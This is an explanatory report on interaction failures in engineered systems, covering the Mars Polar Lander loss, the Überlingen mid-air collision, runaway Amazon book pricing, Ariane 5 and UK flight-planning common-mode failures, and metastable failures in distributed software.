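# Interaction failures in complex autonomous systems

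## What is an interaction failure?

An interaction failure is harm or loss of function caused by the way a system's parts affect one another, or by the way those parts and the people running them affect one another. It can happen even if nothing is broken. In a component failure, which is more familiar, a single part does not meet its specification. The difference matters for autonomous systems (machines that, once activated, carry out a task on their own) because there may be nobody able to spot a bad combination and step in. One example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that was due to land near the Martian south pole on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again.

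### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander could not transmit during its descent, so investigators had no record of the minutes in which the mission ended. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. The board concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early, about 40 metres above the ground.

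The trouble began at about 1,500 metres, when the lander's three legs swung out into landing position while it was still hanging from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground, but the jolt of deployment could also set off a sensor briefly. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive "on" readings as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two such readings, one of less than 10 milliseconds never would, and one in between might, depending on its timing. In leg tests, the average duration of these false signals ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds.

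A false touchdown signal at 1,500 metres would have done no harm if the software had discarded it. In JPL's reconstruction, a stored value for that leg was set to "true" after two positive readings and never reset. About a minute later, the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, and the software checked for any sensor that was stuck on. The jolt had died away by then, so the sensor passed the check. All the conditions for shutdown were now met: a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor, and an altitude at which engine cut-off was allowed. The engines would have stopped while the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. It would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at 20 metres per second or more.

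The board saw "little doubt" that this was the probable cause, but without data from the descent it could not rule out others. Its list of plausible failures, which appears in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, also includes loss of control and surface conditions the lander could not handle. The case for engine shutdown rests on later tests. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister craft, intended for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cut the engines. A test engineer working on the 2001 lander had discovered the fault by accident. He pressed a button that simulated touchdown, realised he had done it too early, let go, and was surprised to see the thrust end prematurely anyway. The fault was real and would probably have destroyed any lander that descended to 40 metres,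 but nobody can show whether this one got that far.

The case is instructive because each rule was sensible on its own. The software began reading the sensors long before landing to keep the load on the processor constant, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on other missions. Any one leg could stop the engines, which protected the lander if it came down at an angle. The check for stuck sensors protected against a broken part. Combined with a leg that jolted its own sensor, these precautions would have shut off the engines in mid-air.

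The failure can also be seen as a defect in a single component, the software. The investigators, whose report Warwick summarised for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, wrote that "the underlying cause was inadequate software design and test". This view has some merit. The requirements for the whole lander included a rule that use of the sensor data should not begin until 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. That rule was never included in the programmers' specification, so the software met its specification but not the requirements for the whole lander. One extra line of code, which resets the stored value to "false", fixed the problem in the software for the 2001 craft.

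Still, the easiest place to fix a problem may not be where it arose. Programmers test a unit of software against its stated requirements, so these tests can't reveal that a requirement is missing. JPL's board also suspected that the mechanical engineers, whose tests had revealed the jolt, had not told the software team about it soon enough, and that the software team may not have explained its touchdown logic to them. "Interaction failure" seems the better label, as long as readers don't take it to mean that nobody made a mistake.

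### Reliability is not safety

Reliability means that parts meet their specifications. Safety means that no harm results, and safety engineers count the loss of a spacecraft as harm. A system can have either one without the other. A lift that jams at the ground floor with its doors open is unreliable but hurts nobody. On Mars Polar Lander, the parts met their specifications but the spacecraft was lost. In six of the lander's leg tests, no false touchdown signal appeared, and in those six JPL had reason to suspect a problem with the sensor or the leg. A dead sensor could not have recorded a false touchdown, so in this design a working sensor was more dangerous than a dead one.

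Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built much of her work on this distinction. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section headed "Confusing Safety with Reliability", and in a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018) she treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". This idea is the basis of her accident model, STAMP, which covers accidents caused by interactions between components as well as those caused by component failure.

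Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to artificial intelligence in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) They argue that a model's scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness describe one component of a system, even when that component is very large. Good scores are necessary, but they don't establish that the whole system is safe, because it also includes data pipelines, interfaces, staff and their incentives. The argument applies regardless of how capable the model is.

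### Where interactions arise

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, writes that unexpected interactions can occur within a system, between the system and its human operators, or between the system and its environment. The lander's fault lay within the system. Setting an alarm clock to "p.m." instead of "a.m." causes a small failure between machine and operator, because the clock rings exactly when it was set to. As an example of an interaction with the environment, Scharre cites eight F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computers all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

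This report covers interactions within the machine and between the machine and its operators. It includes the environment mainly because a change there can trigger either kind of interaction.

Some systems are much more prone to such failures than others. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained the difference by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which a system has when its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible to the people in charge. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage of the process to warm an earlier or later stage, so trouble in one place can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. A dam has little interactive complexity, so when part of it gives way, people can understand what has happened, even if it is too late to do anything.

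The second property is tight coupling. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes Perrow as saying that in a tightly coupled system there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a change in one quickly changes the other. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to notice a problem, improvise, or stop for a while.

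The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* mentions two failures that start a fire and silence the fire alarm. A household version shows both interactive complexity and coupling. Suppose a toaster and a mains-powered smoke alarm share a fuse. The toaster short-circuits, sets fire to a curtain and blows the fuse, which cuts power to the alarm. This is interactive complexity because the fuse worked as intended, and few people would have thought of the toaster and the alarm as connected. Whether the house burns depends on the coupling. Someone in the kitchen would have about a minute to put the fire out, but if everyone is asleep upstairs, nothing slows its spread from the curtain to the rest of the house.

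The Mars Polar Lander failure had both properties, one after the other. The false touchdown signal stayed in memory for about a minute, invisible and harmless. Once the engines stopped, the lander had two seconds left before impact.

Neither complexity nor coupling is enough to cause an accident. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary on aviation safety, points out that both are states, whereas an accident is an event, and a state does not normally produce an event without another event to trigger it. This is a fair correction to Perrow's wording, but it doesn't affect his main claim that such accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems with a lot of both properties.

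Perrow's own category, the "system accident" or "normal accident", is narrower than interaction failure. It requires several failures that interact, and according to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, the test is whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. That test is hard to apply to the lander. The mechanical tests had recorded the false signal. The system requirements included an altitude rule meant to guard against possible false signals, though they did not name the danger. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists, assembled after NASA lost another Mars spacecraft that September, even listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but was reassured by how Lockheed Martin, the lander's builder, described the software. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception to blame disasters on unforeseeable interactions,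 because closer study tends to find that people knew of the hazard and did not act on it. In the lander's case, different people knew parts of the hazard, but nobody seems to have known all of it.

### Where the human stands

A person can sometimes interrupt an interaction failure before it does much damage. The chances depend on the kind of control that person has, and Scharre distinguishes three kinds. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and intervene in time.

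These terms describe a situation more than a type of machine. In Scharre's example, a household thermostat runs with the human out of the loop while the owner is away, and the owner finds out on coming home whether it did what was wanted. If the owner can watch it and change the setting by phone, the human is on the loop, but only while watching. Scharre also notes that a person in the loop needs enough information to make a real decision; otherwise the approval is a formality.

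Controllers could send commands to Mars Polar Lander during its eleven-month cruise to Mars, but during the descent they could neither monitor it nor send it commands. Even a radio link to Earth would not have helped them save it, because there were only two seconds between engine shutdown and impact.

### Why checking the parts is not enough

Lockheed Martin and JPL did test the lander. In June 1997 a test of leg deployment picked up the false signal. Two weeks later the programmers reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. Testers simulated a sensor that was permanently stuck on, and the software correctly marked it as bad and ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the code. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running. This was the test most likely to expose the problem, but the sensors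 were miswired because of an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now responded, but they did not repeat the deployment.

Gaps like this are hard to close because a system has far more combinations of parts than individual parts. Checking each part of a 100-part system once takes 100 checks, but the system contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs of parts and 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700 groups of three. The lander's fault needed at least four things together (the leg, the sensor, the stored value and the radar's altitude reading), and 100 parts make 3,921,225 groups of four. Going from 100 parts to 200 doubles the number of individual checks, but it raises the number of pairs to 19,900 and the number of groups of three to 1,313,400.

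Unlike interaction failures, ordinary programming errors increase roughly in proportion to the amount of code. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and says that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. But removing these errors does not guarantee that correct pieces of code will work well together. Each piece may have many possible states, and even 100 parts that can only be on or off have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Scharre quotes the US Air Force chief scientist's office as saying that autonomous software has "simply too many possible states and combination of states" to test each one.

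The figure of 4,950 is an upper limit on the number of pairs that could interact. Most pairs of parts in a real machine never do, and designers separate parts to keep it that way. Engineers have to find out for each system how many pairs do interact and how many of those could do harm. The limit also leaves out timing, on which the lander's fault depended. The same false signal would have done nothing if it had lasted 9 milliseconds. Engineers cannot work through every combination in a sizable system, but they may not need to. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply to Perrow's pessimism, accepts that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario but maintains that a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of them.

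## How can parts that work as designed fail together?

A combination of sensible precautions probably caused the loss of Mars Polar Lander. Such combinations tend to go wrong in one of three ways: two functions have requirements that cannot both be met, automatic rules react to one another in a loop, or a part and its backup share a weakness.

### Conflicting functions

Telephone engineers call this the feature-interaction problem. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, so that the customer can answer it. Call forwarding on busy sends the second call to another number. If a customer has both services, the exchange detects a busy line and triggers both, but the call cannot wait on the line and also go to another number. If call waiting runs first, the call isn't forwarded, and if forwarding runs first, the customer never hears the tone. Unless someone has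 chosen the order, it may depend on how the software happens to be written.

The general statement needs two features, F1 and F2, and the requirement that each should satisfy, R1 and R2. A feature interaction exists when

F1 ⊨ R1 and F2 ⊨ R2, but F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ R1 ∧ R2.

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊕ means that both features run in the same system, and ∧ means "and". Each feature meets its requirement when it runs alone, but when both run together, at least one requirement fails. Separate tests of F1 and F2 cannot reveal the failure, because both tests pass.

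In the telephone example, the two requirements conflict, so even a perfect exchange could not satisfy both for the same call. In other cases, the requirements are compatible and only the ways of meeting them conflict. This happened near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, on the night of 1 July 2002.

A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on crossing paths. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".

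*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. His transmission took almost eight seconds, and the captain called for the descent before it ended. Just as the pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS issued "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing.

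The Boeing's captain complied. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

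Both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet from 36,000 feet when they collided, which suggests that either TCAS or the controller's instruction alone would have prevented the collision. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. Without the controller's instruction, the Tupolev would presumably have climbed while the Boeing descended. A passage from the investigation, quoted in *Überlingen*, an article on MiGFlug's company blog, confirms that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS.

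The conflict persisted because the controller did not know what TCAS had told the crews to do. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so he depended on the pilots to report them by radio. The Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, but both pilots transmitted at once, and a call from a third aircraft drowned out the rest. Meanwhile TCAS strengthened its instructions to "increase descent" in the Boeing and "increase climb" in the Tupolev. Only the Boeing crew complied, so the Boeing descended faster while the Tupolev was also descending.

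The Tupolev crew had seconds to choose between the two instructions, and the rules did not make clear which one to follow. Investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said TCAS allowed for only one procedure, which was to follow its instruction. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU judged the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

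Not everything worked as designed that night. The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. The late reaction explains why the aircraft came so close, but not why two safeguards meant to keep them apart brought them together. The same conflict had arisen with other people involved in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two Japan Airlines jets an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other by 35 feet, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012).

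The remedy was a priority rule, as it would be for the telephone exchange. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless that is too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, adopted that order of priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug. The BFU also asked for a data link to show TCAS instructions to controllers. With the priority rule alone, a controller can still contradict TCAS, and safety then depends on the crew ignoring the controller.

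### Feedback between automatic rules

At Überlingen the two instructions clashed once, within seconds. Automatic rules can also go wrong gradually, when two of them each take the other's output as input. Each round then starts from the result of the last.

In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

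In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) inferred the sellers' pricing rules from their prices. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. He could not see the sellers' software, but the same ratios recurred for a week, so another explanation is unlikely.

Suppose that bordeebook's copy costs $100. Profnath's price becomes $99.83, and bordeebook's then rises to 1.270589 times that, or $126.84. The next day profnath's price is $126.63, and bordeebook's reaches $160.89. A full cycle multiplies both prices by

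0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

After n cycles, the price is the starting price times 1.268ⁿ. Ten cycles multiply it by about 11, and 29 cycles by about 1,000. The higher of the two sellers' prices peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If both sellers had then left their rules alone, the price would have passed its old peak after 51 cycles, or about seven weeks.

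Both rules make commercial sense. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one from someone else if a customer ordered it, so it needed a price well above the competition and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule would adjust the price once and then stop, so testing either program this way would have found nothing wrong.

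The prices kept rising because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. They would have stayed constant if the product had been exactly 1, and fallen if it had been smaller. Because profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% was enough to make prices rise. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, each cycle would have multiplied the price by 0.9966, and the price would have halved in about 204 cycles. In a longer ring of sellers, where each bases its price on the previous seller's, the product of all the factors determines whether prices rise or fall, and no seller can work that out from its own rule.

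A maximum price in either program would have ended the climb, because the other seller's price would have settled at a fixed ratio to it. Eisen noted that neither program had such a check. The failure did little harm beyond making two books impossible to sell. The 51 cycles ran at one a day, which gave somebody weeks to notice, but at one a second they would have taken less than a minute.

### Shared weaknesses in redundant parts

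Engineers often protect a system by duplicating a part, so that a second one can take over if the first fails. This doesn't help if both fail together. A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several parts that were supposed to be independent.

Take two channels, either of which can do the job, and let each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

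1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that hits both. Shared causes then disable the pair once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million demands, or (0.9/1,000)². The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
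|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

These percentages are illustrative, but in general even a small share of common-cause failures accounts for most of the chance that both channels fail. If every failure has a common cause, the backup doesn't reduce that chance at all. Adding a third channel hardly helps if the common cause disables it too, because the 1 in 10,000 chance of a common-cause failure remains.

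Software can cause that worst case. Two identical parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but two copies of a program that receive the same data will normally make the same mistake. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed this way on its first flight, on 4 June 1996.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its position and motion. They had identical hardware and software; one was active and the other was running as a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a calculation that aligned the units before launch and had no use after lift-off. The software came from Ariane 4, where the calculation kept running for a while so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers preferred not to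 change software that worked.

Ariane 5 also picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a value related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. The attempted conversion caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down first. The active unit did the same within 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data and responded to by swinging the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, and air loads tore it apart.

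Engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was wrong for horizontal speed on Ariane 5, but the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units against it.

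ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) attributes the loss to "specification and design errors" in the units' software. Yet the supplier had followed its specification when it made the processors stop. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced that requirement to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If a part breaks by chance, it makes sense to shut it down and switch to its twin, but here the same response shut down two healthy units. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Gérard Le Lann of the French research institute INRIA therefore treated the loss as a system engineering problem.

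Twenty-seven years later, a similar arrangement failed in British air traffic control. On 28 August 2023, the software that processed flight plans received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace. An independent panel reconstructed how the software processed the plan in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

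The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan; a European system had added them later. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. This was impossible, so the primary system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

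The two systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in different rooms. But they ran the same software on the same kind of hardware, which the Civil Aviation Authority panel identified as a source of common-mode failure. NATS, which runs them, says it had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without such an event. Because the software was identical, both systems failed the first time either one did, whereas independent systems that each failed once in 15 million plans would fail together only once in 225 trillion.

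A third system then prolonged the outage. It held incoming plans in a queue and removed each one only after it was successfully processed, so whenever engineers restored the connection, it sent the same plan again and caused another shutdown. The queue and the processor were both working as designed. Engineers called in the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed six hours after the failure. The disruption affected over 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

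The British case also involved an ordinary defect. The design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer's programmers missed that logic, so the primary system failed. The backup didn't help because, like the one on Ariane 5, it was intended mainly for hardware faults.

Safeguards that look separate can also share a cause of failure outside software. On the night of the Überlingen collision, maintenance had removed the visual collision warning from the Zurich controller's screen, and he did not know it. The centre's direct telephone lines were also out of service for more than eleven minutes, until 55 seconds before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own equipment had warned him two minutes before the collision, tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The BFU found that nobody had assessed the risks of the maintenance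 work beforehand.

### When backups pay

Redundancy is still useful. In the example with 10% shared causes, a second channel cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But UNIDIR warns that redundancy adds hidden interactions and can encourage people to take more risks, a point on which the political scientist Scott Sagan and high reliability theorists disagree. Extra copies can also interfere with each other, as they did in the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

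The value of an identical backup depends mostly on the fault engineers expect. It works well against random faults such as a broken circuit or a local power cut, provided the copies have separate supplies and locations. Engineers need a backup that works differently to protect against a design error. The UK uses diverse software for its most safety-critical functions, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority panel reports that neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic provider that used diverse software for flight plans. The main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second version.

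Diverse software can still share errors, because separate teams may start from the same mistaken specification. Two different programs for Ariane 5's units could both have failed if neither team had known the rocket's trajectory. A backup that works on different principles avoids more of these shared errors, but it may also disagree with the main system. TCAS was independent of the controller in Zurich, so it could detect the danger without him, but its instruction could also contradict his. Designers who add such a backup have to decide beforehand which system takes priority when the two disagree.

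Cheaper measures can remove some common causes without a second design. After the Ariane 5 loss, the investigators recommended switching off software functions that a flight does not need and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). The British system's manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should have kept the secondary from receiving a plan that had already shut down the primary.

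Britain did have a backup in 2023 that worked differently from the automatic system, with people typing in flight plans by hand. It kept the airspace safe, but it handled about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 in busy periods. NATS estimated that manual entry at 80% of automatic capacity would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected manual entry on that scale to introduce more errors, with an unacceptable risk to safety. The Civil Aviation Authority panel accepted that the extra staffing was not justified on grounds of safety or cost. On cost alone this is less obvious, since the failure cost as much as seven to nine years of that staffing and came less than five years after the system entered service. But one failure is too little evidence to estimate how often such failures happen, and a software change removed that fault within three weeks.

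## Why can a failure outlast its cause?

The British flight-planning system kept shutting down because the plan that caused the trouble was still in the queue. Other systems stay down after the original problem has gone because a feedback loop keeps the failure going. This is called a metastable failure.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) described the pattern in systems where many computers share the work. Engineers already knew examples under names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral", but the examples looked so different that few people saw what they had in common. Brooker (2021) objected on his engineering blog that the paper overstated its novelty, because such problems are well known in control systems, health care and operations research, but he thought the subject deserved far more attention than it got.

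### From a brief stall to a lasting overload

Suppose a database can serve 300 requests a second and handles them in the order they arrive. A client that gets no answer within three seconds stops waiting and sends the request again, but the first copy stays in the queue.

At 280 requests per second, the database is healthy and could handle 20 more per second. If it stalls for two seconds, 560 requests pile up. No client waits much longer than two seconds, so none retries, and the spare capacity clears the backlog in 28 seconds.

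A five-second stall, however, causes a failure that continues after the database resumes. By then, the oldest requests have waited five seconds and their clients have already sent them again. The database answers the old copies first, although their clients have stopped waiting for them. Meanwhile, newer requests wait too long in the queue, and their clients retry too. Each request now arrives twice, so the database receives 560 requests a second but can answer only 300. Even though it is working at full speed again, the backlog grows by 260 requests a second and every answer arrives too late.

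Here the stall is the trigger, and the retries are the sustaining effect, the feedback loop that maintains the overload after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) builds on three states that Bronson and colleagues had defined. Below 150 requests a second, the database is in the stable state. Even if every request fails and is retried once, demand stays under 300, so the backlog shrinks and the database always recovers. Between 150 and 300, it is in the vulnerable state. It copes on an ordinary day, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable failure state, where it is permanently overloaded and does very little useful work.

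The limit of 150 comes from a formula in Huang and colleagues' paper:

stable threshold = normal capacity / (load factor × capacity factor).

The load factor is the most the loop can multiply the load by, and the capacity factor is the most it can divide the capacity by. In the example these are 2 and 1, so the threshold is 300 / (2 × 1) = 150. If clients could retry four times, the load factor would be 5 and the threshold would be 60. If retries were unlimited, there would be no stable range.

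A core service at Twitter failed during a test at peak load because of a loop that reduced its capacity. Long queues filled the service's memory, so it spent more time clearing out unused data and less time handling requests, which made the queues grow longer. Operators returned the load to its pre-test level, but the service did not recover until they restarted it.

Fixing the trigger doesn't help a system in this state, so engineers have to break the loop. In the database example, they could turn requests away (load shedding) until fewer than 150 a second arrive, add enough capacity to serve more than 560 a second, or stop the retries.

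Small differences can determine whether a vulnerable system enters a failure that outlasts its cause. Huang and colleagues ran a MongoDB database on three servers, with clients that timed out after three seconds and retried up to four times. They then took away most of the main server's processor time for a few seconds.

| Normal requests per second | Processor time removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
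| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | recovered |

In the run that failed, clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600. The database was still in that state when the experiment ended after 500 seconds. Each row describes one experiment, so repeating the experiments might shift the exact boundary.

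### Why operators accept the risk

To rule out a metastable failure in the 300-request database, an operator would have to leave more than half of its capacity idle. The operator would pay for that idle capacity every day to prevent a failure that may never happen.

The incentive to run more traffic than is safe is stronger with a cache, which keeps copies of popular data so that most requests never reach the database. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that can serve 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Most then time out before the application can copy the answers into the cache, so the cache stays empty even after its servers are working again. To be safe without the cache, the operator would have to keep traffic below 300 requests a second, which would remove the benefit of having one.

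Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, calls avoiding the vulnerable state "a moot solution", and in some cases an impossible one. Operators can still choose how far into the vulnerable range to run a system, but Huang and colleagues describe that choice as a best guess. In a large system, it is hard to predict the effects of more load, larger messages or a slower supplier.

### What outage reports and bug reports reveal

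Huang and colleagues looked for metastable failures in more than 600 reports that companies had published after outages (Huang, 2022). They searched for a temporary trigger, an effect that amplified it, and typical remedies such as load shedding. They found 21 cases and added one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the survey, and engineers used load shedding in over 55% of recoveries. The longest outage, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

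These figures don't show how common such failures are, because the sample includes only incidents serious enough for a public report. Many reports lacked detail, so the team had to use judgment and marked several cases as merely plausible. The share of recoveries involving load shedding may also be too high, because load shedding was one of the signs the team searched for.

The survey also found repairs that could make the next failure worse. Spotify's engineers responded to a retry storm in 2013 by adding more logging to the code that handled errors. In a later incident, the extra logging made each retry take more work, which added to the overload. After a 2014 failure of AWS's SimpleDB database, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying instead of giving up, which would strengthen the loop in another overload.

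Qian, Fan and colleagues could look more closely at causes in *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* because they studied open-source programs. They searched the bug reports of 13 systems for words such as "storm", "spiral" and "domino", reviewed 13,455 reports, and found 33 cases in which a fault degraded the system and the degradation caused more such faults.

In one case, the 600 machines in a Hadoop storage cluster sent regular "heartbeat" signals to a central computer. When one machine missed a heartbeat, the central computer marked it as dead and arranged new copies of its data, more than 10,000 blocks. This work occupied the part of the program that received heartbeats, so signals from other machines went unread. The central computer marked those machines as dead too, which gave it even more data to copy, and eventually the whole cluster crashed. A separate software defect,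 which limited how often machines could resend a heartbeat, made this more likely. Developers fixed the defect and made two other changes, but the problem recurred, according to a later bug report.

In 60% of the 33 cases, the program's response to an error disrupted normal work and so caused more errors. That includes the 24% (eight cases) in which retries overloaded the system. Developers acknowledged that 27% of the fixes were incomplete. The sample is small, and the keyword search would have missed any loop that developers described in other words. But the survey of outages also found that code meant to help a system recover is often part of the loop.

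### Predicting the loop or ruling it out

Bronson and colleagues left open how to build systems that can withstand metastable failures nobody has seen before. Here too, load, timeouts, retries and queue lengths can combine in too many ways to test them all.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search for risky settings in stages. A mathematical model calculates within seconds how queues and retries are likely to develop, and identifies the settings that look risky. A simulation checks those settings in minutes, and an emulation on real cloud infrastructure takes hours. Engineers then stress-test the actual service only where the earlier stages predict a failure.

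In their worked example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The simulated server did not recover in the remaining half hour when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for 35. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 means a 15-second wait, by which time every client has given up, while a full queue of 35 means a wait of 3.5 seconds, which is within the time limit. After the surge, the longer queue mainly held requests that nobody was waiting for, even though it looks like the safer choice because it turns fewer requests away.

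The predictions are approximate. After the surge, retries made up a 20% higher share of requests in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers did not yet know why. They consider the predictions of little practical value until a test of the real service confirms them.

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, proposed another simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, gave a condition that rules them out. They consider systems whose parts would each settle down after a shock if the rest of the system behaved well. They prove that such a system can have a metastable failure only if it contains a loop in which each part's normal actions can disturb the next. For example, clients' retries lengthen a server's queue, which delays its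 answers and causes clients to retry again. Engineers can therefore check the parts in pairs to see which can disturb which. If they find no loop, and the model describes the system correctly, the system cannot fail in this way.

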